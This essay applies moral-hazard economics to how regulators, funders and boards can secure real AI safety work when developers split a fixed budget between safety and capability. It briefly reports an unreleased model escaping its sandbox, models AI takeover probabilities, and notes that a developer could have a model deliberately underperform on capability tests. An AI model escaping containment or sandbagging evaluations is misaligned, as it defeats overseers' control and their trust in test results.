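# Dividing a fixed budget between AI safety and capability work when the overseer cannot see effort

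## The problem: one budget, two uses and effort that cannot be seen

Companies that develop large AI models divide a limited stock of chips and researchers between making the models more capable and making them safer. Regulators, funders and company boards may want more safety work than a company would choose on its own. They can order it or pay for it, but afterwards they can observe mostly money, chips and job titles, and a safety team with a large budget may still do slow or careless work. Economists call this problem moral hazard and have studied it since at least the 1970s, mainly in insurance, employment and company management. The practical question is how an overseer can get more real safety work out of a fixed budget.

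### What the budget buys

Compute is processing power, measured by specialised chips and the hours they run. A developer needs it to train a model (the long calculation in which the model learns from data), to test ideas before committing to a training run, and to answer customers' requests once the model is trained, which engineers call inference. *Most AI compute probably doesn’t go to frontier AI*, from Epoch AI, a nonprofit that tracks the industry, puts OpenAI's compute at the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s, Nvidia data-centre chips that analysts use as a common unit.

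Research staff decide what the chips run. They design experiments, write training code and judge the results. Where spending on staff and compute can be separated, staff cost less. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent $9.7 billion in 2025, including $4.1 billion on research compute and $2.7 billion on inference, which left $2.9 billion for staff and everything else. The Chinese developer Z.ai has published fuller accounts. In the first half of 2025 it spent $183 million on research compute and $72 million on staff, out of a total of $312 million.

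Both resources are divided between capability and safety research. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, counts training stronger models and testing better methods as capability research, and work that makes those models less likely to cause harm as safety research. Safety work includes alignment (getting a model to pursue the goals its developers intend), monitoring what models do, and testing them for dangerous abilities. The distinction is not always clear. Teaching a model to follow instructions more reliably, for example, makes it easier both to control and to sell. Spillover is the capability gain that real safety work produces as a side effect. It gives developers both honest and dishonest reasons to describe the same project as either safety or capability work.

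Capability research, safety research and customers all compete for the same chips. Anthropic describes its compute as "a single, fungible pool", a phrase that Gan quotes from one of its filings. A chip-hour used for a safety test is therefore unavailable for training models or serving customers. Several events in 2026 give a rough idea of how much safety work takes from other work. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*, reports that OpenAI's new safety monitoring adds about 20 percent to the compute that the work would otherwise need. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reports that the company paused frontier training and shifted resources towards safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the sealed environment meant to contain it. Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, reports that Anthropic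 moved dozens of technical employees to safety and security projects, mostly from the teams that train and run its models, then began moving more than 100 others, and also delayed training its next model by at least six weeks.

The budget is fixed only in the short term. Over a year or two, a developer can buy chips and hire people, but it still has to divide whatever budget it has between safety and capability work.

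### Overseer, developer and hidden effort

Economists call the party who wants a job done the principal and the party who does it the agent. Here the principal is an *overseer* who wants the safety work and sets the terms for it. The overseer may be a regulator, outside funder, board or chief executive. The agent is the *developer*, the company or the managers in it who decide how to use compute and staff day to day.

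*Hidden effort* is work whose amount or quality the overseer cannot observe, and so cannot write into a contract. *Moral hazard* is the resulting incentive problem. *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2026) defines it as a situation in which an action is costly to whoever takes it and others observe it imperfectly. The paper distinguishes this from adverse selection, in which the hidden information is a fact about the agent that was true before the two sides dealt with each other. A funder faces adverse selection when it cannot tell which of two laboratories is more competent, and moral hazard when it has picked one and cannot tell how hard that laboratory is working.

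The agent puts in too little effort because it does all the work but receives only part of the benefit. Suppose a task takes 6 units of effort and produces 10 units of benefit, measured on the same scale, and the agent receives half the benefit. The task is worth doing for the two sides together, but the agent would receive only 5, less than the effort it puts in, so it leaves the task undone. The overseer can't object because it can't see the omission, and the agent knows this.

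The standard way to measure the loss from not seeing effort comes from Holmström (1979), *Moral hazard and observability*. In his model, an agent chooses a level of effort, which together with chance determines a payoff. A principal who can see the effort needs only a simple contract that pays an agreed amount for the agreed effort and penalizes anything less. Economists call the result the *first-best* outcome. A principal who sees only the payoff has to make the agent's pay depend on it, since otherwise the agent has no reason to exert itself. The agent then bears the risk of bad luck as well as the consequences of its own choices. The best outcome any contract can achieve in this case is called the *second-best*, and Holmström proved that, under his assumptions, it is strictly worse than the first-best.

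Holmström's worked example is a repairman whose effort sets the average time before a machine breaks down. When effort is visible, the best contract pays the repairman a flat 1/4, and he works at level 1. When effort is hidden, the best contract pays him more the longer the machine runs, and he works at level 1/2. Holmström's weighted sum of the two parties' welfare falls by a quarter, from 3/4 to 9/16, although neither party has broken the contract.

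Harris and Raviv (1979) showed an exception: watching the agent brings no gain if the agent is risk-neutral, which means that it cares about average returns and not about how much they vary. Such an agent can pay the principal a fixed fee and keep the entire payoff. It then bears every consequence of its own effort, so it works exactly as hard as it should. Large companies tolerate risk better than repairmen do, but the exception would apply to an AI developer only if it paid for all the harm its models cause. The harm from a severe accident could exceed everything the developer owns, and it can't pay more than that, so the exception fails in the cases that worry overseers most.

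### What an overseer may fail to see

An overseer of AI safety work may not know the total budget, how it is split between safety and capability work, or the quality of the safety work it pays for. After learning one of these, the overseer would still know little about the others.

Epoch AI estimated OpenAI's total stock of chips by converting the electric power capacity of the company's data centres into chips. For Anthropic, it could say only that the stock was probably above a million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, and its spending figures for that year rest on press reports. This gap in public information is narrowing because companies that sell shares to the public have to disclose more. Z.ai's detailed accounts exist because it listed in January 2026, and Anthropic listed that November.

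A *safety share* depends on the total it is measured against. In the reference scenario Gan uses, a laboratory puts 50 percent of its compute into capability research, 5 percent into safety research and 45 percent into serving customers. Its safety share is 5 percent of all compute or about 9 percent of research compute, and a developer can correctly quote whichever figure suits it.

The division between safety and capability work is harder to see. Mint's *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?* reports that the business intelligence firm Glass.ai searched LinkedIn profiles, company websites and news articles, and identified 373 full-time safety staff among more than 11,000 employees at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI. The first three companies called the estimates too low but declined to supply better ones. Anthropic objected that safety was part of the work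 of all its key teams. That may well be true, and if everyone does some safety work, job titles cannot show how much. The Indian Express' *Claude now leads a quarter of Anthropic’s work on next-generation AI* reported Anthropic's published estimate that safety used about 6 percent of its research compute in one sample week. Scripps News' *AI is now building its own successor* noted in September 2026 that no industry-wide standard requires other developers to publish similar figures.

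A developer's accounts reveal almost nothing about the quality of its safety work. It could meet a spending target exactly while giving the safety team its least experienced people, running tests that its models are sure to pass, or picking safety projects for their use in products. Results are not conclusive evidence of quality either, because a strong team can work for a year on a method that fails, and from outside this looks much like a year of idling. Chance plays the same role in Holmström's model. Quality is hidden effort in the strict sense, while the size of the budget is closer to hidden information, a fact that already holds when the overseer arrives.

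### The same problem at several levels

A regulator facing a company has the widest range of threats. In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026), an economic model of firms that build products on another company's AI, audits and fines raise safety investment without public money, but they reduce the profits from using AI and may slow its adoption. Subsidies raise both safety investment and profits, but the public pays for them. Stronger powers are under discussion. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposes principles for legislation that would let regulators block the training or release of a model whose risks they judged unacceptable. A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would impose prison sentences of up to 20 years on developers who violate a proposed ban on superintelligence.

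Funders can offer money or compute, attach conditions, and decline to renew, but they cannot fine anyone. Their influence depends on how badly the recipient needs the funds. A grant may determine whether a small university laboratory exists, but it will have little influence on Anthropic, whose stock market debut raised $81 billion, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*.

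Inside a company, the board oversees the managers. It can set their pay, replace them or refuse to approve a release. In *Moral Hazard*, a set of lecture slides from the Wharton School, Goldstein treats owners' inability to see managers' effort as the basic problem of corporate finance. Owners would like to pay for effort, but because they cannot see it, they pay for performance, which is only a noisy signal of effort. At OpenAI, the Safety and Security Committee of the Foundation's board may oversee decisions on whether a model is safe enough to move to the next stage, according to the company's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026).

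A board has better access than a regulator, but the managers it questions may not be close to the work. Exame's *'Precisamos levar os riscos a sério'* (2026) summarises an interview in which OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called allocating compute the company's hardest problem and said he does as little of it as possible. Two research leaders decide where research compute goes. An order for more safety work therefore passes from regulator to company, from board to executives and from executives to team leaders, and at each step the person giving the order sees less of the work than the person receiving it.

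### A budget of 100 units

A small worked example makes the disagreement between overseer and developer exact. The developer has 100 units of research budget, with customers left out for simplicity. It puts s units into safety and the remaining c = 100 − s into capability. The two parties value the result as follows:

- developer: 3√c + √s
- overseer: 3√c + 1.5√s

The square roots represent diminishing returns, since quadrupling the resources only doubles the result. Gan makes the same assumption about capability research in his baseline, where halving its compute slows progress to about 71 percent of its former pace rather than 50 percent.

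If the developer moves a little of the budget from capability to safety, it gains 1/(2√s) and loses 3/(2√c) per unit moved. It keeps moving resources until the two are equal, which happens when √c = 3√s, or c = 9s. Because s and c add up to 100, the developer chooses s = 10 and c = 90.

The overseer has the same loss, but its gain is 1.5/(2√s). The two are equal when √c = 2√s, or c = 4s, so the overseer wants s = 20 and c = 80.

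| Division | Value to developer | Value to overseer |
|---|---|---|
| 10 safety, 90 capability | 31.62 | 33.20 |
| 20 safety, 80 capability | 31.30 | 33.54 |

Both parties value capability equally, so they disagree only about the weight on safety. The developer's weight is 1 rather than zero because safety has some commercial value. In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, the firms that build on a model bear costs when it misbehaves, and they will pay more for access to a safer one. Investors may value safety too. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 percent on the day it announced its six-week delay, though other factors could have moved the price. The overseer's additional 0.5 represents harm to people who are neither customers nor shareholders, such as the victims of a cyberattack carried out with the model. The developer earns the revenue from capability but escapes much of this harm.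 In his earlier essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei gave a related warning that commercial incentives can spur a race to the bottom and make the risks more acute.

The numbers are illustrative. Nobody has measured these weights, and different weights would give a different gap. The overseer's 20 matches the 20 percent of compute that OpenAI pledged to alignment research in 2023 only by coincidence.

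Suppose the overseer orders a safety share of 20 and the developer reports 20. If the developer has merely relabelled 10 units of capability work as safety, the true division is still 10 and 90. If the 20 units do go to the safety team but the team works at half its potential, the overseer gets the safety value of 10 good units and gives up 10 units of capability work. Its total is then 3√80 + 1.5√10, or about 31.58, which is lower than the 33.20 it would have had by leaving the developer alone. With these numbers, the overseer gains from the order only if the ordered work is at least 90 percent as effective as the safety work the developer would have done unprompted.

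## Setting the target: how much should go to safety if everything could be seen

Before an overseer works out how to get more safety work from a developer it cannot watch, it has to decide how much it would ask for if it could see everything. In the 100-unit example, that amount was 20 units, the point where a little more safety work would reduce harm by as much as the lost capability is worth. Economists apply this marginal rule to almost any divided budget.

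The target depends only on how much the last unit of work adds. Safety work can be very valuable in total even when one more unit would add little, and a neglected line of research can deserve more money even if it has produced little so far.

Gan shows that with square-root returns, each use should get a share of the budget proportional to the square of its weight. The overseer's weights are 3 on capability and 1.5 on safety, with squares of 9 and 2.25, so the overseer would spend 80% on capability and 20% on safety. The developer's weights are 3 and 1, which give a split of 90% and 10%. The overseer therefore wants twice the developer's safety share, although its weight on safety is only 1.5 times as large.

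Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, applies the same rule to a whole economy. He asks how much of its income a country should spend to lower the chance that AI kills everyone, counting only people who are already alive. At the best level, the ratio of safety spending to consumption is the product of three numbers:

- the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1 percent
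- the size of the remaining risk
- the value of a person's remaining life, in years of consumption

Multiplying the low values of 0.01, 1 percent and 180 gives 1.8 percent. Jones's full model gives 15.8 percent of GDP at its central values.

The rule can also set safety spending at zero, because if the first dollar does less good than it costs, later dollars will do no better. In Jones's model this happens if the risk is one-fifth of his central value of 1 percent, or if spending is one-fifth as effective. Gilson (2026), writing for Stanford's business school, reports that the best level of spending averaged slightly more than 8 percent of GDP across 10 million simulations, but was zero in about a third of them.

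A developer can't use these figures as the share of its budget to spend on safety. One percent of US GDP is more than $310 billion a year, over thirty times Anthropic's total spending in 2025. Jones's formula is still useful as a list of what anyone proposing a target needs to judge. Of the items on that list, the effectiveness of the next unit of safety work usually has the least evidence.

### Three uses of compute

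Gan models a single developer's compute. His starting point, which he calls full speed, is the division given earlier, with 50 percent for capability research, 5 percent for safety research and 45 percent for customers. The model begins when AI can fully automate software engineering and ends when it outperforms top human experts at virtually all mental work, which takes 18 months at full speed. During this period, compute doubles every six months and better models make research faster. The danger is that humans permanently lose control over AI, which has a 75 percent chance of happening during those 18 months in the main scenario.

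That 75 percent is a judgment, as are most of the important inputs. It comes from *How to pace the US frontier*, an August 2026 policy proposal in which the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, offered its numbers "for the sake of example".

Gan divides the danger into two equal parts. One part builds up with every month that people use a model of a given capability. The other comes with each gain in capability, however slowly the gain arrives. Both shrink as safety research adds to a stock of knowledge, S:

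hazard per month = (danger at the current capability and pace) × e^(−S)

Adding about 0.69 to S halves all later hazard. At the full-speed safety share of 5 percent, this takes about eight months. A larger share s speeds up learning according to:

learning rate, relative to a 5 percent share = ½ + ½√(s / 5%)

The first half is learning that needs no dedicated compute, such as what a developer finds out by studying models already in use. The second half grows with the square root of the safety share. Raising the share from 5 to 10 percent multiplies that half by 1.41, so total learning speeds up by about a fifth. Raising it from 5 to 14.8 percent speeds up total learning by 36 percent.

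Three times the compute makes learning only 36 percent faster, but knowledge accumulates. After 18 months, the monthly hazard is about 43 percent lower than it would have been at full speed.

### What a given sacrifice buys

Gan's regulator sets a limit on customers' losses in advance, called a service budget, and then minimises the risk of catastrophe within it. Gan doesn't try to say how much those losses matter compared with catastrophe. In the main case the limit is 11.5 percent of the value customers would have received over the 18 months. Their value also grows with the square root of their share of compute, so this loss corresponds to a cut in that share from 45 to 35.2 percent. The difference goes to safety, raising its share from 5 to 14.8 percent. If that share stays constant, the probability of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57.7 percent.

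Larger sacrifices produce more safety. In the table, all the extra safety compute comes out of the customers' share, and capability research keeps its 50 percent. The two middle columns show the constant division.

| Value customers lose | Customers' share | Safety share | Catastrophe probability, constant share | Catastrophe probability, early-weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 45% | 5% | 75% | n/a |
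| 11.5% | 35.2% | 14.8% | 57.7% | 51.0% |
| 34.5% | 19.3% | 30.7% | 40.9% | 36.0% |
| 69.1% | 4.3% | 45.7% | 31.2% | 30.0% |

The 14.8 percent figure is the safety share that a chosen sacrifice allows, and it would be a mistake to quote it as the best share. To apply the marginal rule, an overseer must also judge how losing some services compares with lowering the probability of catastrophe. In Gan's figures, moving another percentage point of compute to safety at the 14.8 percent allocation reduces customers' services for the period by about 1.3 percent and the probability of catastrophe by about 1.4 percentage points. An overseer should stop there only if it thinks those two amounts are equally important. Someone who believed the 75 percent figure would almost certainly move more compute to safety.

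Timing also matters a good deal. With the same loss to customers, the regulator can lower the risk to 52.1 percent by putting 25.8 percent of compute into safety at first and returning to 5 percent when capability is 30 percent of the way to the endpoint. A twelve-step schedule that starts with more than a third of compute in safety and drops to 5 percent at the halfway point lowers the risk to 51.0 percent. Safety knowledge gained early protects against nearly all of the later danger, and customers lose less when compute is diverted early because there is less of it and the models are worse.

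If the risk at full speed is 25 percent instead of 75, the same constant share lowers it to 16.3 percent and the twelve-step schedule lowers it to 13.8 percent. Each approach removes the same proportion of the total hazard (the monthly hazards added up over the period) at either risk level. For early-weighted spending, that proportion is just under half.

The case for spending early is less secure than it looks from these figures. In Gan's baseline, a 5 percent share produces the same amount of knowledge each month even though compute doubles every six months. If learning depended on the absolute amount of compute instead, part of the reason to spend early would disappear. Safety research may also become more productive as AI improves, though nobody knows by how much. The AI Futures Project thinks extra time is much more useful later, because smarter AI systems can help with alignment. It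 criticises constant shares because they mostly add time at low capability levels. Gan calculates that safety research would have to become more than about three times as productive over the period before it could make sense to raise safety compute relative to customers' compute.

### Who gives up the compute

Compute for safety can come from customers without delaying any new capability. Taking it from capability research slows progress, which gives safety knowledge longer to build up before each capability arrives but also exposes people to each generation of models for more months. In the baseline the first effect is much larger, so a percentage point of compute taken from capability research removes 25 percent more hazard than a point taken from customers. Taking that point from capability research delays the endpoint by only about three days.

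The delay hurts customers because they wait longer for better models and for the end of capability research, which frees its chips. If all those chips can serve customers at once, customers' share of compute jumps to 95 percent at the endpoint, so postponing it hurts them a lot. It is then better to take the extra safety compute from customers from the start. If the chips can't serve customers, perhaps because the developer built its data centres for training, delay does little harm and capability research should contribute as well. The two sources are equally good if customers would end up with 63.5 percent of compute.

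Few people could predict that share today, but the developer's current division of compute can settle the question without it. With an 11.5 percent service budget, capability research should give up compute whenever it uses more than 64 percent of the total, whatever happens to the chips afterwards. At that level, each percentage point is a smaller fraction of the research effort, so losing it causes less delay, and customers are already short of compute. When capability research uses less than 42 percent, the compute should come from customers instead, again whatever happens to the chips.

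Developers fall on both sides of the 64 percent line. Gan collects estimates that put research and development at about three quarters of OpenAI's compute spending in 2024, about half in 2025, and about 60 percent of Anthropic's in 2025. He reads Anthropic's accounts for early 2026 as pointing to capability research, although the relevant figure, at least 73 percent, includes free users and some safety work.

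The answer also depends on the size of the request. If customers would have to lose more than about 30 percent of their services, taking chips from capability research loses less value, even if all those chips could later serve customers. The answer depends too on how quickly the value of additional service to customers diminishes, which Gan treats as a choice about valuation and doesn't estimate. If a fourth root replaces his square root, the chips should come from capability research in every case.

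This dispute matters little for a modest target. At the 11.5 percent service budget, allowing cuts to capability research improves the best twelve-step schedule by at most 0.9 percentage points, compared with the 6.7 points gained by moving from a constant share to that schedule.

### Spillover and the best share

A regulator may have to choose safety's share of the budget before anyone knows how well safety research works. Gan examines this problem with 13 versions of the model. In some, safety research is only a quarter as productive as in the baseline, or its results lose half their value as models improve. Three versions include spillover, where each unit of safety compute contributes as much to capability as a fifth of a unit of capability research. The regulator commits to one constant division, and Gan compares the result with that of the division the regulator would have chosen if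 it had known which version was true.

Without spillover, an uninformed regulator does almost as well as an informed one. At the 11.5 percent service budget, the committed division is never more than 0.15 percentage points worse than the informed choice. With spillover, the shortfall reaches 5.9 points. Productivity changes how much good a given share does, but it hardly changes which share is best within the service budget. If safety work also brings better models sooner, however, customers recover part of their loss, so the same service budget allows more safety work, and a regulator that didn't know about the spillover would ask for too little.

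Low productivity is still harmful. When safety research is a quarter as productive, the committed division is the regulator's best available choice, but it lowers the chance of catastrophe only from 97.9 percent at full speed to 96.7 percent.

Spillover also raises the target in the 100-unit example. Suppose that each unit of safety work also produces a fifth of a unit of capability work. Moving a unit to safety then reduces capability work by only 0.8 units. The overseer's best safety share rises from 20 to about 30, while the developer's own choice rises from 10 to about 15, so the gap between them grows from 10 units to almost 15.

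Spillover from safety work to capability helps an overseer who values faster progress but hurts one who is trying to slow development. In Gan's model and the 100-unit example, capability has value, so spillover is a benefit. The AI Futures Project also assumes a rate of one fifth, so its proposed 25 percent safety minimum would advance capability as much as an extra 5 percent of compute for capability research. Under rules that left capability research only 5 percent, this would double the effective amount. Neither Gan nor the AI Futures Project has measured the rate.

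### How far to trust the numbers

The AI Futures Project says it is highly uncertain about both the speed of AI progress and the difficulty of alignment. In its example, a regime in which outside assessors limit each company's risk would lower the chance of AI takeover from 75 to around 40 percent. Gan instead assumes that a 12-month pause at the start would have that effect, and works backwards to how productive safety research must be. Under this assumption, the early-weighted schedule reaches a risk of 51 percent. It would reach 43 percent if the pause left a 30 percent risk, and 58 percent if the pause left 50. The 50/5/45 division and the square-root returns to research are also assumptions.

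The qualitative findings seem to deserve more weight than the percentages. The 63.5 percent threshold, for example, doesn't change when the starting risk drops from 75 to 5 percent, and it stays between 61.8 and 65.3 percent under the other ways of constructing the hazard that Gan tried.

Gan's regulator can also see every use of compute and enforce any division, and his developer has no aims of its own. These assumptions make the model suitable for setting a target, but they rule out hidden effort. The closest equivalent to hidden effort in the model is low productivity. If all safety learning were half as fast, the committed division would leave an 88 percent risk.

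An overseer unsure how productive safety research is could instead set a limit on risk and let the safety share adjust. In a companion paper, *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), Gan compares the two approaches. A fixed division keeps development on schedule but lets risk vary with the productivity of safety research, while a ceiling limits risk but lets the delay vary. A regulator that promises both a risk ceiling and a maximum delay needs a lower bound on that productivity, because if research is too slow, the developer can't accumulate enough knowledge before the deadline. So an overseer who sets a ceiling still has to judge the quality of safety work.

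### The call for one third

The best-known numerical target is one third of AI research and development budgets. *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2023; published in *Science* in May 2024) calls on major technology companies and public funders to put at least that share into safety and ethical use. IDAIS (2023), a statement from a dialogue between Chinese and Western scientists, asks leading developers to spend at least the same share on AI safety, and governments to fund academic and non-profit work in at least the same proportion.

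Bengio and colleagues base their argument on how great the danger is and how neglected safety research is. They estimate that only 1 to 3 percent of AI publications concern safety. They expect that larger models alone will not solve problems such as overseeing systems more capable than their overseers or understanding how a model reaches its decisions, and that some of these problems need breakthroughs. They also think that being unprepared would be far worse than preparing too early.

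These are good reasons to spend more. If returns diminish, a field with 1 to 3 percent of the papers probably has good projects waiting for money. But the reasons don't justify one third in particular, and the paper contains no calculation that does. It also says little about how much the next unit of spending would achieve, and it acknowledges that technical work may not solve the problems in time. The figure is best understood as a judgment that safety deserves funding of the same order as capability.

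The one-third target and Gan's 14.8 percent are shares of different totals. Gan's figure is a share of all compute, including what customers use, and amounts to about 23 percent of research compute. The one-third target covers money as well as chips, and a broader range of work, including reducing bias and building defences against misuse. If a developer applied the target to compute alone and kept capability research at 50 percent of all compute, safety and customers would each get 25 percent. By Gan's formula, customers would then lose about a quarter of the value of their services, roughly twice the loss in his baseline.

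In the 100-unit example, one third is the right target for an overseer whose weight on safety is about 2.1, compared with 1.5 for the original overseer and 1 for the developer. A weight of 2.1 isn't extreme, since many people who worry about catastrophic accidents would probably choose a higher one.

### Whether a developer has a safety budget

All these targets are based on the idea that a developer with a bigger safety budget gets more safety. Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* examines when this is true. Redwood, a nonprofit that works on controlling untrustworthy AI systems, has often used the idea in its research.

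It works well when someone who cares about the result chooses how to spend the last unit. One example is a developer that shares the overseer's concerns but is in a hurry, perhaps because a reckless rival is a year behind. Such a developer picks the measures that reduce risk most for their cost. It also works when employees who understand the risks bargain with their managers, for instance by threatening to quit, and can choose which measures the company adopts.

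Pressure from outsiders works differently, because a company that wants to satisfy a regulator, the public or its less informed staff will choose whatever does so with the least burden on itself. An outside risk assessor has to focus on points it can justify to its own audience, so the company will focus on them too. Legislators have to choose measures in advance, partly by how easy they are to verify, and companies lobby over the details. Redwood Research concludes that under this kind of pressure there is no general safety budget to increase. It suggests judging each proposed measure by its benefits and by how hard it would be to get the company to adopt it, with the burden on the company as only one factor.

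This is a serious problem for share targets, since a regulator setting a share is the kind of outsider Redwood has in mind. In the 100-unit example, an order for 20 units was worthwhile only if the work was on average at least 90 percent as effective as what the developer did unprompted. If the original 10 units stay as good as they were, the 10 added to please the regulator must be at least 80 percent as effective. Good safety projects might meet that threshold, but measures chosen for show probably wouldn't.

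A share also gives a developer no particular reason to take precautions that involve little research. The AI Futures Project mentions building models whose reasoning people can follow, even when this costs more, and giving a named person the authority to withdraw a model that misbehaves. For this reason, it considers a limit on risk the better target. Redwood agrees that such a limit would lead to efficient choices, but doubts that a government would ever adopt a realistic one. It expects companies to impose risks of perhaps 10 or 20 percent a year, and thinks a government that believed those numbers would do something far more drastic than set a threshold.

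A 2026 proposal from the Institute for Progress, a US think tank, would have the government specify which kinds of automated AI research could cause severe harm, and at what threshold. Past that threshold, the government would encourage companies to move chips and people from that research to serving customers, building new applications or doing safety work. This ties the target to a particular danger, but someone still has to decide how much to move.

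The objection is weaker inside a company. A board or chief executive can let safety researchers choose the projects, which is close to the case where Redwood thinks the budget idea works. So a share of the budget is a more sensible target for a board than for a legislature, unless the legislature can also influence who spends the money.

### Signs of a badly set target

The target is best judged by the last few units of safety spending. If safety teams leave chips idle or run experiments much larger than their questions require, the target is too high or the teams are short of something other than chips. If strong safety proposals wait months for compute while capability teams use it on experiments they barely care about, the target is too low. An overseer with some access can ask both groups what they would do with 1 percent more compute and what they would drop with 1 percent less.

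It is also a bad sign if no evidence could change the target, because a percentage that nobody plans to revisit probably came from a negotiation. The target should usually change with new estimates of the risk or of how well safety research works, and with large changes in the developer's total compute.

If an order doesn't specify where the compute should come from, the developer will take it from whichever use the developer values least. Everyone else might lose less if it came from a different use.

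The overseer should also be suspicious if a developer meets a new target in its first report without reassigning any chips or staff. Either the developer was already doing that much safety work, or the definition of safety work is loose enough to include what it was doing anyway. If the safety share doubles while capability advances at the same pace as before, the change may have come at customers' expense, spillover from safety work may have made up the difference, or the developer may have relabelled existing work. The overseer can't tell which from the share alone.

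## Deciding how strongly to reward measured results

An overseer that learns little from the safety share can pay for results instead. A board might give managers a bonus when a new model resists attempts to misuse it, and a funder might make its next payment depend on a test score. But results depend partly on luck and reflect only some of what the overseer wants, so the amount of money that should depend on them is often much less than they are worth.

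### One task and a noisy result

In the simplest case, a developer has one task and chooses an effort e. The overseer sees a result x, which equals e plus random noise with variance σ², and pays a fixed sum plus a reward of b for each unit of x. Holmström (2016), in *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, puts the cost to the developer of this risky pay at ½rσ²b², where r measures the developer's risk aversion.

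Suppose effort costs the developer ½e². It keeps working until another unit of effort costs as much as it earns, which happens at e = b. If each unit of effort is worth p to the overseer, the two sides together gain

pb − ½b² − ½rσ²b²

The first term is the value of the work, the second is the cost of the effort and the third is the cost of the risk. The fixed sum doesn't appear because it only divides the gain between the two sides. The gain is largest when

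b = p / (1 + rσ²)

With p = 1 and rσ² = 1, the best reward is 0.5. The developer then does half the work it would do if the overseer could see its effort, and the joint gain is 0.25 instead of 0.5. A reward of 1, the full value of the work, would lead the developer to do all of that work, but its loss from bearing the risk would cancel the entire gain. If the variance of the result were four times as large, the best reward would fall to 0.2.

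A company with many shareholders can absorb most of this risk, so its r may be small. A manager whose bonus depends on one test, or a laboratory funded by a single grant, has a larger r.

The reward in this model is linear, with the same payment for every unit of measured results. A bonus for reaching a target is easier to announce, but people can game it. Holmström gives the example of a salesperson with a monthly target. If she is far below it near the end of the month, or has already met it, she does best to push sales into the next month. Similarly, if a safety team gets a bonus for scoring 90 on a test, it has a strong incentive to gain one more point by any means when it is at 89, but almost no incentive to do so at 75 or 95.

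An overseer can also look for more evidence of effort. Holmstrom proved in 1979 that any further evidence, however imperfect, can make both sides better off, as long as it adds something to what the result already reveals. His later lecture illustrates this condition with burglary insurance. If precautions affect whether a burglar gets in but not how much he takes, the policyholder should pay a fixed amount of any loss and the insurer should cover the rest. By the same logic, if a developer's precautions affect whether a model escapes its sandbox but not what it does once outside, the developer's pay should depend on whether the model escapes, not on how much damage it does.

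People may discover a flaw in a model's training a year after release, so a bonus paid to managers over several years can reflect more of their work than one paid at launch.

### Two tasks, one of them unmeasured

AI developers have at least two tasks, capability work and safety work, and capability is much easier to measure. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, discuss the same difficulty in schools. Teachers should teach both basic skills, which standard tests can measure, and curiosity and creative thinking, which the tests miss. Paying teachers by test scores may make them work harder, but it also gives them a reason to stop teaching what isn't tested.

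The two-task model is easiest to follow with a specific cost of effort:

cost = ½(e_c² + e_s²) + δe_c·e_s

Here e_c is effort on capability and e_s is effort on safety, each measured relative to the positive amount the developer would choose without any reward. A negative value means the developer does less than that amount. The number δ describes how the tasks interact. If δ is positive, more work on one task makes work on the other harder, as when the same researchers have to do both.

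The overseer can measure capability, with noise, and pays b per unit. It can't measure safety at all. The developer adjusts each effort until the marginal cost equals the reward:

- capability: e_c + δe_s = b
- safety: e_s + δe_c = 0

Solving the two equations gives e_c = b/(1 − δ²) and e_s = −δb/(1 − δ²). When δ is positive, any reward for capability reduces safety work. If the two kinds of effort are worth p_c and p_s per unit to the overseer, the joint gain is

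[(p_c − δp_s)b − ½b²] / (1 − δ²) − ½rσ²b²

and the reward that makes it largest is

b = (p_c − δp_s) / (1 + rσ²(1 − δ²))

This is a special case of Holmstrom and Milgrom's general formula. The table keeps p_c = rσ² = 1, as in the one-task example.

| δ | Value of safety, p_s | Best reward for capability | Change in capability effort | Change in safety effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | any | 0.50 | +0.50 | 0 |
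| 0.5 | 1 | 0.29 | +0.38 | −0.19 |
| 0.5 | 3 | −0.29 | −0.38 | +0.19 |

When the tasks don't interact, the best reward is the same as before. When they compete and are equally valuable, it should be a little over half as large. When they compete and safety is three times as valuable, the overseer should charge the developer for capability results. In that last case, an overseer who ignored safety and kept the reward at 0.5 would lower the joint gain by 0.63 compared with no reward, while the right charge would raise it by 0.10.

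The overseer has two ways to encourage work it can't measure well. It can reward results on whatever poor measure of that work exists, or it can weaken the reward for the competing task. When no measure of safety exists, it can only do the second.

A precise measure of capability doesn't by itself justify rewarding capability. Without noise, the best reward in the second row would rise from 0.29 to 0.5, but so would the best charge in the third row. If safety were exactly twice as valuable as capability, the best reward would be zero however precise the measure was.

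Work on one task can also make the other easier, perhaps because the same tools and experiments help with both. If δ is −0.5 and p_s is 1, the best reward for capability is 0.86. Spillover is a separate effect that concerns what safety work produces rather than how hard it is to do. If each unit of safety effort also adds a fifth of a unit to the measured capability result, a reward for capability also rewards safety work a little. With δ at 0.5, a given reward for capability still reduces safety work, but by 40 percent less than it would without the spillover.

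There is decent evidence that people respond to rewards in this way. Prendergast (1999) surveys research on incentives and reports that workers shift towards the tasks that earn them money. Holmstrom and Milgrom point to fast-food chains, which run some restaurants themselves and franchise others. Franchisees pay the chain at most 10 percent of sales, while managers of nearly identical company-owned restaurants typically get no bonus for sales or profit. Unlike a franchisee, a salaried manager doesn't bear the loss from neglecting the long-term value of the business, so the company avoids giving the manager a strong reason to chase this month's sales.

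Holmstrom and Milgrom note that a negative reward, such as a charge for capability, fails if the agent can lower its measured performance at no loss to itself. A developer charged for each point on a capability test could train its model to answer badly, or not try hard on the day of the test. If the overseer can't prevent this, its best option in the third row is to pay nothing for capability.

### Customers also pay for capability

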